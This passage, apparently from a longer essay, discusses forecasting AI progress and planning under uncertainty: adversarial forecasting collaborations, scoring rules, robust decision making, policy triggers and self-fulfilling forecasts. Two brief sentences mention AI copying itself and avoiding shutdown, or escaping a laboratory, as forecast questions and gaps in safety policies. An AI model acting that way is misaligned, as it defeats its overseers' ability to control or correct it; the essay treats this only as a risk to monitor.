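Rival schools can also agree in advance on what would count against each of them. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation that judges could not tell from a human's, before the end of 2029. The terms were public and both men put their names to them. But McCaslin's superforecasters rated knowing the outcome as only 0.27 per cent as informative as knowing the full answer about extinction, so the bet could be settled without settling the underlying disagreement.

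The joint study that Tetlock and colleagues propose would have the schools bet on their disagreement. For example, Radical Skeptics might give a 10 per cent chance that the study will find a large advantage for experts on forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and Moderate Meliorists might give 50 per cent. If the study found such an advantage, the odds in favour of the Meliorists should rise fivefold, so an observer who began at even odds would give them an 83 per cent chance of being right. If it didn't, the odds should shift towards the Skeptics by a factor of 1.8, and the same observer would give them a 64 per cent chance. Each side would first have to describe the other's position to the other's satisfaction, and reviewers would mark down anyone who later explained away the result.

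Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the closest trial so far. For eight weeks in spring 2023, 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, worked together to find questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent.

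One of the best questions was whether an independent tester such as METR would report that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, hardly mattered to either side.

This shows that opponents can agree on test questions, but that the answers may do little to resolve their disagreement. The two groups disagreed less about whether things would go wrong than about when. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A question due in 2030 could do little to show which date is closer to the truth.

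### Objections to keeping score

Some critics object that precise questions miss what matters. The 1995 chess forecast was exact and correct, but a computer that could beat Kasparov could do almost nothing else. Muehlhauser admits that the things that matter most to his employer's grants are often nearly impossible to define, or would take too much work to define.

One remedy Muehlhauser mentions is to write the vague forecast down and name a person who will later decide whether it came true. This keeps the question that people care about, but it is expensive and makes the result depend on the judge. A more practical compromise is to record several precise questions beside the vague one, so that the judge's verdict can be compared with their answers. A judge who declared that AGI had arrived when the answer to every precise question was "no" would have to explain the discrepancy.

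Keeping records may also change how people forecast, because someone whose colleagues can see every answer may stay close to the group's view or avoid strong claims. Tetlock promised his forecasters anonymity to spare them professional embarrassment, while Muehlhauser's colleagues can see who made each forecast. Neither tested which arrangement gives better forecasts. A proper scoring rule at least does not reward needless caution, such as that of the person who answered 40 per cent to every question.

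Prizes can push people the other way, towards extreme forecasts. Suppose a contest has ten questions that are all truly 50–50. An honest forecaster, who answers 50 per cent each time, is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who answers 0 or 100 at random beats that by getting at least eight right, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. Among a hundred people guessing this way, five or six would probably finish ahead of the honest forecaster, and one of them would take the prize. Karger and colleagues paid only the best five people in each scored group of more than 400, so their contest had this weakness. Paying everyone according to their score removes it. Readers of the record can also be overconfident if they treat a lead over thirty questions as proof of skill.

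The most serious objection for AI is that the results may come too late. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks are often saturated within two years of their release, and that even yearly reviews would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They want monitors to follow several measures continuously, using tests that the developers have not seen. McCaslin's most informative question, worth 6.34 per cent as much as the full answer, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response. If that resolved as "yes", the score would come too late to be of much use to a government.

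Short-range questions can ease this problem. A ministry that recorded a few dozen well-chosen one-year forecasts would know within about eighteen months which of its advisers were badly wrong about the pace of change. Scores on 25-year forecasts are mostly useful to later governments. Tetlock's panellists gave their first answers in 1988, when few people expected anyone to show skill over 25 years, and the results appeared in 2023.

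## Using uncertain forecasts in policy decisions

Governments usually have to decide before anyone can tell how accurate their forecasts are. A ministry told that AI may replace most programmers at any time between 2027 and 2070 must still set next year's budget. It could plan for the most likely date, or look for a policy that works acceptably across the whole range, which often requires a much less precise forecast.

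### Choosing for one future or for several

Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare in case AI does most office work by 2040. It can do nothing new, start a small retraining programme that it can expand quickly, or pay for a full programme now. The table gives invented total costs in billions of pounds, including both the programme and the harm to people who lose their jobs. A policy's regret is its cost minus the cost of the lowest-cost policy for the same future.

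| Policy | Slow change (50%) | Steady change (30%) | Rapid change (20%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new programme | 0 | 12 | 60 | 40 |
| Expandable programme | 4 | 8 | 25 | 5 |
| Full programme now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Slow change is the most likely future, and if it happens, the best policy is to start no new programme. But if change is rapid, having no programme would cost 40 billion more than the full programme. The expandable programme is never more than 5 billion worse than the best choice, so a government that wants to avoid a large mistake would pick it.

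A careful analyst would weight all three futures by their probabilities instead of planning only for the most likely one. This method also favours the expandable programme, which has an average cost of 9.4 billion, compared with 15.6 billion for no programme and 20 billion for the full one. If the chance of steady change is kept at 30 per cent, the expandable programme has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of rapid change is above about 4 per cent. An expert who puts that chance at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 can therefore support the same policy. If experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 10 per cent, the choice would depend on the forecast, but the forecast would be too uncertain to settle it.

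The RAND report *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a method called robust decision making for cases of "deep uncertainty", where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. A robust policy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the values of all the parties involved.

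### Testing policies against thousands of futures

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. They used a simple model of the economy, population and environment that divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. Each set of assumptions about matters such as growth rates, clean-up costs and how much pollution nature can absorb produced one future. A computer then searched for futures in which a given policy had high regret on any of four measures of human welfare.

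One study first tested 16 fixed policies, each of which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount. Every policy failed badly in at least one future. Mild policies failed where pollution grew quickly, and strong ones wasted money where pollution would have largely stopped being a problem anyway. One mild policy did well in three futures modelled on an environmental research group's published scenarios, but failed when the assumptions behind one of them changed slightly. A government that tested the policy only on those three scenarios would have thought it safe.

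Next they tried policies that set pollution targets for 2010 and adjusted the measures every year to meet them. The strictest policy failed where the target was extremely expensive to reach. Their best policy, which they called "Safety Valve", kept the target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost went above 1 per cent of output. A government could do something similar by selling unlimited pollution permits at a fixed maximum price.

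The Safety Valve policy did badly in 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues introduced probabilities only at this point, whereas most analysts ask experts for them at the start. They calculated that each of the 51 futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any other before a different policy became the better choice, giving the 51 a combined probability of just under a fifth. When colleagues suggested adding a sudden technological advance, the ratio fell to about five and the combined probability to about 12 per cent. They acknowledged that the model was too simple to guide real environmental policy, but a minister could more easily judge whether a group of futures has a one-in-five chance than estimate dozens of separate probabilities.

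A later paper, *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, clusters the futures in which a policy fails, so that policymakers can see what those futures have in common and what hedging against them would cost.

The computer method needs a model that links policies to outcomes, but Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a validated model of how AI's abilities turn into changes in society. People therefore have to compare futures by judgement. RAND's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop in June 2024 where 12 participants considered two futures for 2045, one highly decentralised and one less so, and looked for policies that might lead to them. Because both futures were pleasant, the exercise could suggest policies but was a poor test of how they might fail.

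### Plans with triggers

Safety Valve did better than the fixed policies because it changed with circumstances. Lempert and colleagues draw on assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar developed at RAND, which divides an adaptive plan into shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts. Shaping actions are meant to bring about a better future, hedging actions limit the damage if a worse one arrives, and signposts, like the tram council's passenger counts, are signs that planners should change course. For the retraining programme, a shaping action might be a tax break for employers who retrain staff. The government could hedge by paying colleges to keep spare places, and use a fall in entry-level office vacancies as a signpost.

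A trigger is a signpost with a level fixed in advance, and that level has to allow for the time a response takes. Suppose the ministry thinks office jobs will be at risk once AI can complete a month's work, about 160 hours, on its own, and that expanding the programme takes two years. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of task AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019. At that pace, that length grows about elevenfold in two years, so the ministry should start expanding when AI can complete tasks of about 15 hours.

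The British government's figures for 2024 to 2026 imply a doubling about every three months. At that pace the trigger should be about 40 minutes, a level AI had already passed by February 2026. The ministry therefore still needs a forecast to set a trigger, because the right level depends on how fast AI will advance between the signal and the event. If starting late would be worse than starting early, the ministry should use the fastest credible pace.

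Planners also have to decide whether a trigger should start a review or an action. Sarma and colleagues prefer a review. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, that people dispute what a threshold means once it is reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

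In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) calls for firmer commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards, but these triggers are internal to each company and cover one type of hazard at a time. None clearly covers a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but cannot improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do if a given event happened. Some participants might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

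The argument for commitment comes partly from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha explains that people invest less when they doubt that others will act. The same doubt could affect competing AI companies.

Mengesha also describes the drawbacks of triggers. False alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. Indicators also need constant funding, or monitoring becomes occasional. A workable compromise would be for the trigger to start a review automatically and for policymakers to choose a response from options prepared in advance. For the 15-hour trigger, the plan could require the minister to decide within 60 days whether to open the spare college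 places, and to publish the reasons. A trigger is of little use if the ministry can't act on it, so *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the capacity and resources to act early and to scale up their response.

### RAND's advice on AI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues address three of their eight recommendations mainly to US policymakers who use forecasts. The other five concern ways to improve forecasting, such as independent checks on influential models.

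Planners should use a forecast to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than build a plan around its central date. If the median forecast for human-level AI is 2047, a government should not schedule its preparations for the 2040s on that basis, because such medians can shift sharply within a year. Planners can use the spread of forecasts to choose an early, a middle and a late scenario, then check whether each agency has a plan for all three.

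They also recommend that governments set triggers for action and match them to the subject. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Labour policy can respond to observed job losses and wage changes. Research funding should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

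The third recommendation is to ask how outcomes would change under different choices. Suppose a government can afford to reduce the risk of only one of two equally bad disasters. The first has a 20 per cent chance of happening, which a policy would cut to 18 per cent. The second has a 5 per cent chance, which a policy of the same cost would cut to 1 per cent. The government should act on the second, but a forecaster who reported only the 20 and 5 per cent figures would point it towards the first. Conditional forecasts like these are more useful to a government, though harder to score.

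All this advice assumes that there is time to watch and respond, but Sarma and colleagues warn that there may not be. Early in 2026, some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. If they are right, governments would have to do much of the preparation far faster, or it would come too late. Unemployment insurance and retraining capacity, for example, take years of legislative and administrative work to build, so a government that waits for job losses before starting would leave workers unprotected.

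Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should immediately start on whatever they can do quickly. Their warning also implies a limit to adaptive plans. If a measure takes four years to prepare and the shortest credible forecast is two years, no trigger can come early enough. The government must either begin now or accept that the measure will not be ready if that forecast is right.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

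Publishing a forecast can change what happens, as Gordon and Helmer's panellist objected in 1964. The best-known case in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the observation became a target. The American semiconductor industry's association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

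The target was useful because making a new generation of chips takes machines, materials and design tools from many companies, and these all need to be ready at about the same time. A shared date let each company invest without waiting for the others.

A forecast is also hard to score when people work to make it come true. Moore's law was remarkably accurate, partly because an industry spent billions of dollars making it accurate. This weakens one of the more encouraging findings about old technology forecasts, that those about computers did better than the rest. Forecasters of computing had a trend that an industry was working to maintain, an advantage that forecasters of fusion power lacked.

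AI forecasts may also influence the outcomes they predict. In Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, company heads were the best at predicting AI's abilities, but they also decide how much to spend on making those predictions come true. Sarma and colleagues add that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Forecasters and AI companies also share social circles, so they may make the same mistakes.

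A successful warning looks like a bad forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 30 per cent chance if the government does nothing, and publishing that figure prompts action that cuts the chance to 5 per cent. The person who gave the warning should expect a Brier score of about 0.11, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. Someone who had said 5 per cent would expect a much better score, about 0.05, even though that forecast would not have prompted anyone to act.

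Organisers can reduce the problem by asking for two forecasts, one assuming no new policy and one assuming that the government acts, and scoring only the one whose condition comes true. The warning then does not count against the forecaster, though nobody will learn whether the 30 per cent was right. Organisers should also record who received the forecast and what they did. Without that record, a later checker cannot tell a false alarm from a prevented disaster.

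### Whether weak forecasts do more harm than good

Critics worry that this advice gives weak forecasts false authority, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction forecasts. Helmer would reply that planners are more likely to prepare for contingencies when given a probability than when given a single confident prediction. He added that forecasts need not be very good, since even a slight average improvement in plans may be worth the cost. Sarma and colleagues would have policymakers avoid relying heavily on any particular predicted year.

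Lempert and colleagues' method is easier to defend because it does not present a probability as a finding. It gives the minister a threshold, such as the 4 per cent in the retraining example, and the minister then judges which side of it the true value is likely to be on. However, simulating thousands of futures can also give the results false authority, since all of them come from one model.

Another objection is that preparing for every future sets no priorities. Sarma and colleagues partly agree. They note that if fear of catastrophe is enough to justify spending, it can justify almost any amount, and that premature rules may favour large companies over small ones and discourage research in ways nobody can measure. They would therefore start with measures that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical staff in government and the ability to test AI systems.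 Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if advanced AI arrives soon, so a government that adopts them should state that assumption and revisit it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, set priorities for national security in a similar way. They would put avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

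Regret also helps to set priorities, because it excludes losses that no available policy could prevent. In the future where Safety Valve did worst, even the best alternative left the world worse off. Such a future is a reason to look for new policies, but it counts against an existing policy only to the extent that another would have done better.

The hardest objection to answer is that a robust choice depends on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose a critic adds an extreme future to the retraining table, in which having no programme costs 200 billion, the expandable programme 60 and the full programme 25. The expandable programme's largest regret rises from 5 to 35, while the full programme's stays at 20, so the rule of smallest regret now picks the full programme. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) confirmed, using a standard test problem about polluting a lake,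 that the choice of scenarios affects how robust a policy appears.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* acknowledges that a handful of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased. Lempert and colleagues recommend using as many as possible and keeping doubtful ones, because leaving out an important future does more damage than including an impossible one. They also use a computer to search for futures that would make the favoured policy fail, and invite sceptics to propose more. The analyst can then calculate how likely a sceptic's future must be to change the choice of policy. In the retraining example, the full programme has the lower average cost only if the extreme future has a probability above about 23 per cent, assuming the other three futures keep their relative odds. Everyone can see that the choice depends on this probability, though the minister still has to judge whether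 the extreme future is that likely.

Analysts also use judgement earlier, when they decide what counts as plausible. Lempert and colleagues generated 5,000 combinations of assumptions and discarded more than half because the resulting populations in 2050 seemed unrealistic. No search can find a future that the model cannot represent. A ministry that had built its futures from the 2010 Japanese survey, which left out AI, could have tested every policy thoroughly without noticing the omission.
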